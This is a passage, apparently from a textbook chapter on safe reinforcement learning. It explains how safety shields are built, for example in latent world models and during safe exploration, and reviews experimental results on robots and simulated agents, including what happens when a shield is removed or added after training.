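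The shield increased computing time per episode by 5% to 45%. It had to check candidate actions at only 7% to 29% of steps, because the robot was far enough from danger during the rest.

### Shields inside a world model

This shield still requires the positions of the robot and the obstacles, which a camera image does not give directly. A world model avoids this requirement by using two neural networks. An encoder compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state $z$, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.

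He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, introduced shielding on such a model. They added a third network that labels latent states as safe or unsafe. Before each action, the shield simulates possible futures (20 in the paper's grid world) and overrides the action if too many of them contain an unsafe state.

In a grid world with forbidden squares, the shielded agent entered a forbidden square 0.30 times per test episode, compared with 2.25 times for the unshielded agent. During training, the shielded agent entered forbidden squares 1,262 times and the unshielded agent 2,306 times. When the layout kept changing, the shielded agent had nearly as many training violations as the unshielded one (14,018 compared with 15,309). An agent whose shield had access to the simulator's own program had no violations in either version.

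He and colleagues had to leave the shield off at first because an untrained labelling network might classify every state as unsafe, and the shield would then block the exploration needed to correct the network. Once the shield is on, it checks only two steps ahead in the grid world and takes a random action if it finds no safe one.

### The moment when a spill becomes unavoidable

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, do not use a fixed horizon. Their task is to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. A classifier $\ell(z)$ is negative when candy is already on the table. A second function, $V(z)$, is negative when a spill is coming whatever the robot does:

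$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next latent state. Suppose the robot has just yanked the bag upwards by its closed end. Nothing has spilled, so $\ell=1$, but every action leads to a spill with $V=-1$, so $V=-1$ already. This is the stop-sign car that has not yet reached the sign but can no longer stop. The shield replaces an action if $V$ at the predicted next state falls below a threshold.

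The elimination procedure for the water tank could compute such a set exactly. Here the latent state has hundreds or thousands of numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues have to approximate $V$ by reinforcement learning inside the world model, with a discount $\gamma$ that gives distant failures less weight. If $\ell$ is 1 for safe states and −1 for failures, a state that is certain to fail in $k$ steps has the value $1-2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.9$, a failure seven steps away gives 0.04, which looks safe because it is above zero. A higher threshold partly corrects this. The real robot's threshold of 0.3 would catch failures up to nine steps away at this discount.

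In tests on a simulated car for which the exact answer is known, the image-based shield avoided a crash from 240 of the 250 starting states where one was avoidable. A shield that knew the car's true position and equations of motion avoided a crash from 246.

For the real robot, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 sequences of random actions, 150 successful grasps and 150 spills, and labelled the spills by hand. They trained a deliberately bad policy by demonstrating an unsafe grip on bags sealed on the inside. This policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the shield and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four involved a single Skittle. The shield did not interfere with a good policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the shield.

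The shield also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two of the three kinds of M&M's bag, intervening too late for one of them. M&M's bags are stiffer, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented them as similar to the bags in the training data, although the network that predicts motion had not been trained on how they move.

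This kind of shield does nothing until the last moment, then takes over completely. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) returns to the barrier condition to make the intervention smoother and tests it on the same candy task. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies a latent reachability shield to obstacle avoidance on a real humanoid robot.

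### Staying where the world model has data

A world model always produces a prediction, even for situations unlike any in its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a simulated car driving into a region missing from that data. The model predicts that the car will jump out of the region to a safe place, so a shield based on this model would let the car drive in.

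One response is to make the safety estimate more cautious. In *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022) predict a distribution for the worst future violation and require a chosen quantile, not just the average, to be safe. They report far fewer violations during training.

Seo and colleagues treat unfamiliar situations as failures in their own right. They train several networks to predict the next latent state, and the disagreement $u$ between them indicates how unfamiliar a transition is. The classifier in the equation for $V$ becomes

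$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. This is negative if the state is a known failure or if the disagreement exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The shield then steers away from both, early enough to avoid them.

Conformal prediction calibrates the threshold $\epsilon$ on recordings held out of training. This guarantees that transitions in familiar runs will rarely exceed the threshold. It therefore limits false alarms, but not how many real hazards the shield misses, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar situations.

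In simulation, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

| Shield | Success | Failure | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar situations only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar situations | 72% | 20% | 8% |

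Avoiding unfamiliar situations cut failures by a third compared with the shield based only on recorded failures, but the robot still failed one time in five. The new shield also overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the other shield. On a real robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and the new shield again had a lower failure rate.

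### Models that agree on the wrong answer

Disagreement between networks only reveals missing data. Networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake, which Seo and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. Cao and Bansal demonstrate this problem with a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast as expected in one slippery area. The 1,500 training runs contained no such area, and nothing in the images caused the networks to disagree about it, so disagreement stayed low everywhere and the car crashed.

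Much like a model monitor, Cao and Bansal's own shield measures the distance at each step between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the new image. The adaptive conformal rule turns these distances into a radius, and the shield uses the lowest value of $V$ within that radius of the next prediction. When predictions are good, the radius is small and the shield seldom intervenes. In the slippery area, the errors grew, the radius widened, and the shield turned the car away in time. They also report significantly fewer failures than with earlier latent shields, both in simulation and on hardware.

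The published guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. To avoid meaningless latent states, the method caps the radius at a value set from calibration runs. The theorem assumes that the new run is exchangeable with those runs, which is false if the new run includes a slippery area that none of them contained. The theorem also bounds only how often the latent state falls outside the radius, which does not directly bound how often the car crashes. Like the prediction monitor for the stop-sign car, the shield allows for an error only in the next step, and the function $V$ still assumes that the car moves normally after that.

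### What the latent state leaves out

A proof about the stop-sign car holds if its few written premises are true. A latent shield, however, depends on the accuracy of the encoder, the motion network, the classifier and $V$, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that it has no formal assurances when these contain errors. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, therefore classes such shields as empirical safeguards.

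Some hazards are invisible to the shield from the start. A Skittles bag that is sealed inside looks like an open one, but lifting it by the closed end causes a spill only if the bag is open. If the two bags produce the same latent state, the shield has to either block the lift for both or allow it for both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies how much needless blocking such overlaps cause. It compares three ways of using safety labels: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, adding the labels to the world model's own training, and training a separate encoder on the labels alone. None of these methods can recover information that the camera didn't record.

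Gaps in the data can also make a shield too strict. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data from a car that never turned right, the shield marked states unsafe if the only escape was a right turn.

A designer can write a rule that a car must not pass the sign without having seen a car do so, but a classifier needs examples of spills to learn what a spill is. In the block-pulling task, the shield failed in 28% of runs when it was trained only on successes and in 20% when it also learned from failures. Someone therefore has to produce the failures, such as the 150 spilled bags of candy or the 90 failed attempts recorded for the Jenga robot. For a car, most of these recordings would have to come from a simulator, which has an assumed model of its own.

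## Verifying safety while the agent explores

An agent without a reliable simulator has to collect its data in the real environment, and its shield determines which data it can collect. On the icy road, a robust shield that starts without data allows only "slow" in the lane, so the agent never collects the data needed to show that going fast is within the 5% limit.

To end this deadlock, either the agent takes some actions before anyone has shown that they are safe, or the designer finds evidence elsewhere.

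### The cost of evidence

Suppose a designer wants to be 95% confident that an action causes harm at most 5% of the time. The simplest test is to try the action repeatedly and accept it if it never causes harm. If the risk were 5%, the probability of $n$ harmless trials in a row would be $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n=59$, so the test takes 59 trials.

To show with 95% confidence that an action's risk of failure is at most 5%, the designer needs 59 independent trials without a failure. An action with a true risk of only 1% still has a probability of $1-0.99^{59}$, or about 45%, of failing at least once in those trials and so not passing the test. If the risk is exactly 5%, the 59 trials cause about three failures on average. A test that allows one failure needs 93 trials. For a risk limit of 0.1%, the designer needs 2,995 trials without a failure, and an action with a fifth of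 that risk again has about a 45% chance of not passing.

Estimating each transition separately does not avoid these accidents. On the icy road, a designer who used Hoeffding's inequality needed about 1,520 fast drives to show that a slide was rare enough. If a fifth of these drives end on the verge and a fifth of those cars then slip into the ditch, gathering the evidence puts about 61 cars in the ditch.

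Evidence about a danger is much easier to gather when the agent can learn from harmless observations, as when the car in the stop-sign example tests its brakes far from the sign. If each transition has its own unrelated probability, the agent can learn about risky actions only by trying them in the states where they are risky.

### Acting, estimating and recomputing

Brorholt and colleagues let the agent learn its policy, its model and its shield at the same time, whereas Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect all their samples first. The adaptive method works as follows:

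1. Set the count of every transition to zero.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts and compute a shield.
3. Run a fixed number of episodes, 1,000 by default. At each step, take a random action with a probability of 5%, and otherwise the best action that the shield allows.
4. After each step, update the policy and add the observed transition to the counts.
5. Go back to step 2 until the training budget runs out.

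The default shield is robust and uses linearly updated intervals. It has a risk limit of 5%, a tolerance κ of one percentage point and a horizon of 100 steps.

The fallback rule for states where no action meets the limit matters most at the start of exploration. Without data, the worst-case probability of harm can be close to 1 for nearly every action. These probabilities are then within one percentage point of each other, so the shield allows all of these actions. A very pessimistic model can therefore produce a shield that blocks almost nothing. In most of the experiments, the robust shields relied mainly on the fallback rule until the first update.

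Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations and repeated each run 100 times. They used five simulated environments:

- In *aircraft*, the agent must keep its distance from another aircraft that changes altitude at random.
- In *antlion*, an ant walks around a predator to reach a goal and is more likely to slip towards the predator the closer it gets.
- In *sinkholes*, the agent chooses between goals with different rewards and may slip into holes on the way.
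- In *crossroads*, it picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other brings more reward but more risk.
- In *gravity*, it visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in.

The experiments compared the adaptive shields with two baselines. One was an agent with no shield, whose only penalty for violations was lost reward. The other was an agent with a shield computed from the true probabilities.

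In most environments, the agent with the adaptive shield had about as many violations during training as the agent whose shield used the true probabilities. The unshielded agent was generally less safe, especially in the crossroads and gravity environments. It received a large penalty for each violation, but its frequent rewards outweighed the rarer penalties.

The shield also affected how much of the environment the agent visited. In one antlion run of 10,000 episodes, agents with robust shields reached the goal along a few narrow paths, while the unshielded agent explored more freely around its route. An agent whose shield used single estimates instead of intervals hardly left the starting area.

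### How far ahead the shield looks

The final policies show the effect of the shield's horizon most clearly. The table gives the average reward and the share of unsafe episodes:

| Shield | Crossroads, reward | Crossroads, unsafe | Gravity, reward | Gravity, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
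| 75 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In crossroads, the agent took the dangerous road with shield horizons of up to 75 steps, just as it did without a shield. At 100 steps, it switched to the safe road and gave up almost half the reward. The agent makes the important decision at the start, so a shield whose horizon is shorter than the road can miss too much of the risk.

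In gravity, every increase in the horizon reduced both the number of unsafe episodes and the reward. But part of the lost reward was due to the uncertain model rather than to safety itself. With the true probabilities, the shielded agent earned 19.86 and was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes. With the adaptive shield and a horizon of 100 steps, it was about as safe but earned only 8.27. With a robust shield that used Hoeffding intervals, it had practically no unsafe episodes but earned −2.56.

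### How often to update the shield

More frequent updates seem obviously better, since each one uses more recent data. The results for the default robust shield do not bear this out. Each cell gives the reward and the share of unsafe episodes:

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94, 12.9% | −10.74, 9.7% | 78.71, 5.4% | −2.32, 0.0% |
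| 1,000 | 14.89, 8.3% | 5.27, 4.5% | 57.05, 3.6% | 8.27, 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 14.72, 7.0% | 6.06, 4.0% | 57.93, 3.6% | 12.92, 8.2% |

Frequent updates made the final policy less safe in the aircraft and antlion environments. In gravity, they made it safer but eliminated its reward, and in sinkholes, they increased its reward but made it slightly less safe. In crossroads, the result was the same at every update interval. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single interval suits every environment.

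One possible reason is that an early update uses very little data, so the new shield is biased toward the routes the agent happened to try first. A later first update leaves the agent under the initial shield, which blocks few actions, for longer. This could improve the final policy but might also allow more accidents during training.

Each update also disrupts learning. In antlion, sinkholes and gravity, the reward dropped after the first update because the agent had different actions to choose from, then recovered as the policy adapted.

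### When a robust shield leads to a less safe policy

Brorholt and colleagues found that robust shields were not always safer than optimistic ones, even though a robust shield assumes the worst. In the aircraft case, the default robust shield did not give the safest policy, and the policy it led to was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes.

The proposed explanation is that the agent often visits the first tolerable route it finds, so the intervals there become narrow. Less familiar routes keep wide intervals and therefore have higher worst-case risks. Suppose route A has a true risk of 8%, and after many visits its interval is 7% to 9%. Route B has a true risk of 3%, but after a few visits its interval is 0% to 20%. Neither route meets a 5% limit in the worst case, so the robust shield uses its fallback rule, which allows A, whose worst case is 9%, and blocks B, whose worst case is 20%. The agent stays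 on the more dangerous route and collects more data about it, which narrows A's interval but not B's.

An optimistic shield uses the lower bounds, 7% for A and 0% for B. It blocks A and allows B, so the agent finds out that B is safer. But if B's true risk were 15%, the agent would learn this only by having accidents.

A robust shield protects the agent against errors in its estimates for the actions it takes, but the agent can still miss a safer alternative. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and making it stricter over time. This would put most of the risk in early training, so it suits settings where early accidents do little harm.

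### Random steps that ignore the shield

In the adaptive method, the agent has a 5% chance at each step of choosing randomly from all actions, including those the shield blocks, and the shield does not check these random choices. A 100-step episode has a 99.4% chance of including at least one. The shield therefore cannot guarantee safety during training, even if its model is perfect.

In Crossroads, if the agent has just two actions at the start, random choices send it down the dangerous road in 2.5% of training episodes. With a 40.1% risk of harm on that road, about 1% of all training episodes would end in harm, even though the final policy always takes the safe road.

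Brorholt and colleagues also tested a version that picks random actions only from those the shield allows. In some environments, this had no significant effect on the reward because the first route the agent found was already good. In the antlion and gravity environments, the agent missed routes with higher rewards because it eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had approved one route.

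Choosing exploratory actions more carefully might reduce this problem. Brorholt and colleagues propose favouring states and actions with little data instead of choosing uniformly at random. The active version of μlearning goes further and experiments only with actions that every remaining candidate model allows. This requires a model in which safe experiments provide information about the unknown danger.

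### Expanding a known safe set

Another way to explore is to start with something known to be safe and move outwards in small steps. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) developed this idea for choosing settings rather than sequences of actions. One application was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where doctors look for the most effective setting but must avoid painful ones.

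Their algorithm, SafeOpt, needs a starting set of safe settings and a limit $L$ on how quickly the measured quantity $f$ can change. If $\ell(x)$ is a lower bound on $f$ at a setting $x$ and $f$ must stay above $h$, another setting $x'$ is safe if

$$\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two settings.

As an example, suppose a car has to find out how fast it can take a bend with a radius of 50 metres. The tyres can provide 6 m/s² of sideways acceleration, and the bend requires $v^2/50$. The agent knows neither fact. But it can measure how much grip is left, and it knows that this reserve changes by at most 0.8 m/s² for each m/s of speed. At 10 m/s the reserve is 4, so every speed up to $10+4/0.8=15$ m/s is safe. The next steps are smaller:

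| Speed tested | Grip in reserve | Safe up to |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 m/s | 4.0 m/s² | 15.0 m/s |
| 15.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 16.9 m/s |
| 16.9 m/s | 0.3 m/s² | 17.3 m/s |

The car gets close to its true limit of 17.3 m/s without sliding. If each measurement can be off by 0.5 m/s², the agent has to subtract this from the reserve and stops increasing the speed at about 16.6 m/s. An agent given the equation for the bend could have calculated the limit after the first measurement. SafeOpt requires only a bound on the rate of change, but it needs more trials.

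SafeOpt considers only safe settings that might enlarge the safe set or might be the best, and tests the most uncertain of these. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and eventually finds a setting almost as good as the best it can reach safely. The best setting overall may be out of reach. For example, if a painful range separates two useful ranges of stimulation, SafeOpt stays in the range where it started.

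### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can switch directly between settings, but a robot must pass through the states in between to get from one state to another. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore adds two conditions for visiting a new state: the agent must be able to reach it from the safe set, and it must have a safe way back. The paper's algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe.

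They tested it with a simulated Mars rover on real terrain data covering 120 by 70 metres. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, and it knows the height of the ground only where it has been. One corner has a crater that the rover can enter but not leave, much like the states where the stop-sign car is unharmed but can no longer stop.

SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements and stayed out of the crater. Without the requirement that it be able to return, the rover soon got stuck. When it checked for a way back but not for steep slopes, it drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe climb. A version that met both conditions without seeking measurements that would enlarge the safe set was safe, but explored only a small part of the area.

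The theorem widens the confidence intervals over time so that they all hold at once. Turchetta and colleagues found this too cautious and used a fixed width in the experiment, which aims for safety at each measurement instead of over the whole run. By the paper's formula, the interval extends 1.4 standard deviations in each direction, and a normally distributed value falls below such an interval about 8% of the time. A stricter slope limit of 25° gave the rover some protection.

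### Optimism about reward and pessimism about safety

SafeMDP has to list every state, which is impossible for most robots. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, expand a set of safe policies instead. Their agent learns a model of the motion together with its uncertainty and keeps a set $\mathcal Q$ of plausible models. It then chooses a policy by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{f\in\mathcal Q}\ J_r(\pi,f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f\in\mathcal Q}\ J_c(\pi,f)\le d,$$

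where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected reward and cost of policy $\pi$ under model $f$, and $d$ is the cost limit.

The agent assumes the most favourable plausible model for reward and the least favourable one for safety. Suppose that, across the plausible models, a new driving style has a reward between 5 and 12 and a safety cost between 0.2 and 0.8. If the cost limit is 1, the agent tries the new style because its reward might be 12, compared with 8 for the current style. If the limit is 0.5, the agent rejects the new style because its cost might be 0.8. An optimistic shield would accept it under either limit because it would assume a cost of 0.2.

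An agent that only seeks reward might never enlarge the safe set. Training therefore begins with a phase that replaces $J_r$ with a measure of the model's uncertainty along a policy's trajectory. The agent picks the safe policy from which it expects to learn most. As the uncertainty falls, the worst-case costs of other policies also fall, so more policies meet the limit.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policies meet the cost limit in every episode and the agent eventually finds a policy that is nearly optimal among the safe policies it can reach. The proof needs at least one policy known to be safe at the start. It also assumes that the motion is smooth, which a sudden patch of ice would violate, and that a bound on the motion's complexity is known. The limit applies only to the expected cost, as in any constrained MDP.

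The theorem's estimate of how many training episodes are needed is very large. It grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the estimate by at least 64.

In experiments with a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the agent used Gaussian processes and incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty and an exploration method with no safety constraint both incurred costs, but they earned more reward afterwards.

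For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian processes with several neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much their predictions disagreed. Because these networks start untrained, the agent first collected data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. After this warm-up, it violated the constraints far less than the other methods, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them. The warm-up was under 5% of the total data, but on a real robot it would be the most dangerous part of training. As and colleagues assume it takes place in a controlled or supervised setting.

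### Exploring until the fallback has to take over

ActSafe ignores reward during its uncertainty-seeking phase, so the agent may perform poorly in that phase. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) introduces SOOPER, an algorithm meant to avoid this. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy, which may come from a simulator or old recordings, and uses it as a fallback.

At each step, the agent estimates what would happen if it took its preferred action and then handed control to the cautious policy. It goes ahead if

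$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far and $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost. Otherwise, the cautious policy chooses the action. With a limit of 10 and a cost of 4 so far, the agent may take an action with an estimated future cost of 5 but not one with a cost of 7, leaving aside the discount $\gamma$.

The agent trains its policy in the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from there, so it learns to stay in control only where it can earn more reward.

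Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent meets the expected-cost limit in every episode. They also bound the total reward lost during training compared with the best safe policy. Their proof needs smoothness assumptions like ActSafe's. It also needs a cautious policy that is at least as safe as the best policy from every state, which is hard to check in an unfamiliar environment. In their experiments on standard benchmarks, SOOPER was safer and earned more reward than the other methods. They also used it to train on a real robot.

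### An agent that has to try everything

All of these methods leave parts of the environment unexplored if the agent cannot reach them safely. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that an agent that never stops exploring can end up destroyed or incapacitated.

In the strong version of asymptotic optimality, an agent's expected future reward must approach the best possible from its current position, in every environment that a computer program could describe. The agent cannot rule out any of these environments in advance, and the environment never restarts, so a mistake may be permanent. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this danger by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other.

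The theorem also assumes that the true environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, for every possible event, the probability is 1 that either the event happens or the agent eventually loses any real chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what the paper calls incapacitated.

The proof considers an agent that has pressed a button a hundred times without benefit and never presses it again. Its experience is compatible with an environment in which the next press brings maximal reward forever. In that environment the agent would remain far from optimal, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to press the button again. The same argument applies after any number of presses, and to any sequence of actions that the agent keeps having the chance to try. If each attempt has a 1% risk of destroying the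 agent, its probability of surviving is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

The theorem does not specify when the destruction happens, so an agent could survive for any practical length of time by waiting longer and longer between attempts. For a shielded agent, being "incapacitated" is not necessarily bad, because the designer wants to make a crash impossible. Cohen and colleagues use the word because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many other abilities before it could no longer destroy itself.

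The main reply is that a good policy need not be optimal in every conceivable environment. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, even though this meant he could never be sure. Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that weighs all possible environments by their probability may reasonably stop exploring.

In one example, one action always earns 0.5. The other earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. Trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so it is worth doing. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever earn 1 falls to about 1%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stays with the first action. This is the right decision given what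 the agent knows, even though it may miss out on a higher reward forever.

The theorem does not apply to SafeOpt and ActSafe because they guarantee only the best result within the safe set they can reach. Their smoothness assumptions also rule out some of the environments in which one more attempt would drastically change the outcome. If these assumptions are wrong, the agent can miss a better policy or accept a dangerous one.

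Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simulated grid with permanent traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. The mentor chose about 7% of the actions, and Mentee earned more reward than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

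The mentor makes only the exploratory steps safe. When Mentee acts on what it has learned, it can still enter a trap because its model is wrong about a situation the mentor never showed it.

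## Verifying safety when the trained policy is used

Once training ends, the agent can stop taking random actions, but its policy may still fail in situations it has rarely met. The designer can remove the shield at this point or keep it. If the agent trained in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, the designer can also add a shield for the first time. Another option is to analyse the finished policy in advance and run it without a shield. These arrangements verify different things:

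| Arrangement | What a proof covers | Environment the model must match | Effect of a wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield in training only | Every training step | Training environment | Accidents or lost reward in training |
| Shield in use only | Every step in use | Real environment | Accidents or lost reward in use |
| Shield in both | Every step | Both environments | Accidents or lost reward in either |
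| Fixed policy verified in advance | Every step this policy takes in use | Real environment | Accidents in use, with nothing to block them |

Suppose the stop-sign car trains in a simulator where its brakes decelerate it at 6 m/s², while the real brakes deliver only 4 m/s². A shield computed for 6 m/s² is correct in the simulator, so the car never passes the simulated sign. On the road, the same shield lets the car keep accelerating until it is too close to the sign to stop in time. Engineers who measure the real brakes can compute a new shield before the first drive, but the policy will not have trained under the new restrictions.

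### How a policy comes to depend on its shield

Near the sign, the shield replaces every attempt to accelerate with braking. Because of this action aliasing, training gives the agent no incentive to learn which choice is dangerous. If the designer removes the shield after training, the policy may drive past the sign.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends crediting each result to the action that was executed, here braking, instead of the one the policy proposed. The agent then no longer learns that accelerating stops the car, but it still never experiences what accelerating would do. Some common algorithms can learn only from the current policy's own choices. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) points out that for these algorithms, the training record has to contain the proposed action.

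Könighofer and colleagues measured this dependence with their online shields in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. They trained four agents for 270,000 steps each. The rewards encouraged an agent to win by cutting off the other snake, which meant getting dangerously close to it. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
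|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

Without a shield, the agent that had trained unshielded won most often, since it had learned from its own collisions. Penalizing the shielded agents for blocked actions during training closed less than half of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that these penalties are hard to learn from because they fall on moves that might lead to a collision later, not on the move that causes it. They conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs one after training. With the shield on, all four agents won about equally often, so in this game shielded training did little to improve the final policy.

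Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found a much stronger dependence in a simulated drone. The drone had to follow a figure of eight that reached slightly outside the area where it was allowed to fly, so the task kept pulling it towards the boundary. In shielded training, the agent also lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction. The average returns, out of a possible 250, were:

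| Training | Return with shield | Return without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No shield, penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Shield, light penalty for corrections | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Shield, penalty ten times heavier | 210.7 | 210.7 |

The agent with the light penalty could hardly follow the path without its shield. The heavier penalty preserved the average return, but all the policies still violated the constraints when run without a shield. A good return without the shield is therefore no evidence that the shield is no longer needed.

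*CBF-RL* (2025) trains a robot with both a shield and a reward for safe behaviour, so that it can run without the shield afterwards. When the shield was removed in simulation, the policy still reached its goal, while a policy trained with the shield alone did much worse.

### Removing the shield gradually

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) compared sudden and gradual removal of the shield in six grid worlds. The agent could not observe its exact state, for example because its position readings were noisy. The shield tracked every state the agent might be in and allowed only actions that were safe in all of them.

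After 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, the researchers either switched the shield off or began lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. Each episode could contain at most one violation. Averaged over the six worlds, sudden removal led to 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards, while gradual removal led to 27 and 5. Agents that never had a shield had 3,153 and 1,023, and agents that kept theirs had none.

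When the shield is removed gradually, it still protects the agent most of the time, but the agent occasionally experiences the consequences of a forbidden action. This protection partly explains the low number of violations during training, so the 5 violations afterwards are better evidence that the agent had learned the constraint. Carr and colleagues recommend removal mainly for overly cautious shields, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical.

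While the shield is on, its guarantee depends on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. If the specification only forbids harmful states, the guarantee still holds when the model includes transitions that never occur in reality. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model must include exactly the transitions that can occur. For example, if the model wrongly includes a transition that opens a locked door, the shield could let the agent enter a room it can never leave.

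### Verifying a fixed policy in advance

Carr and colleagues mention another reason to remove a shield, which is that it can make the trained agent easier to analyse formally, for example with tools that verify neural networks. Such an analysis considers a policy $\pi$ that will not change any more. In the formula for the stop-sign car, the policy then replaces the free choice between braking and accelerating:

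$$[(a:=\pi(x,v);\ \mathit{plant})^*]\;x\le m.$$

The proof only needs to cover the states this policy can reach, so it may succeed for a policy that a cautious shield would often override. It can also account for risk over a whole drive, such as the icy-road driver's 49% risk of landing in the ditch, which the shield's step-by-step test missed.

However, the proof covers only the policy that was analysed. After any further training, someone has to repeat the analysis, whereas a shield's proof covers any policy used with it. A wrong model is also more dangerous than with a shield, because nothing blocks the policy's mistakes. If the real engine is stronger than the modelled one, the car can reach combinations of speed and position that never occurred in the analysis, where the proof does not apply. A shield at least repeats its test at every step with the measured speed and position.

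A proof that the final policy is safe does not show whether the agent caused harm during training. Carr and colleagues define safe learning as a sequence in which every policy used in training meets the specification, but an offline analysis checks only the last one. Their unshielded agents violated the specification in well over half of training episodes. If such an agent's final policy passed the analysis, the proof would still be valid despite those violations.

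### Adding a shield after training

A policy trained without a shield can learn behaviour that a shield later blocks. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in five simulated systems, including one in which a car had to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. They repeated each training run ten times and evaluated each policy in 1,000 simulated runs.

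For the car, the average cost was 11,371 when the shield was added after training and 6,912 when the agent trained under it, a reduction of 39%. In the first case, the shield corrected 13.5 actions per run. When several safe replacements were available, choosing the one with the lowest expected cost reduced the average cost only slightly, to 10,768. Agents trained under the shield also did better in the other systems.

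Even if the assumed model is correct, the evidence that this shield is safe is only statistical. To build it, Brorholt and colleagues divide the states into small cells and simulate each action from several evenly spaced points in every cell. They treat the cells these simulations reach as the only possible outcomes, so the shield can miss outcomes from states between the sampled points. To test for such errors, they ran an agent that took random actions under the shield for a million episodes. None ended in a violation, which shows with 99% confidence that at least 99.9995% of such episodes are safe. But every episode took place in the model used to build the shield, so the test could not detect differences between that model and a real car.

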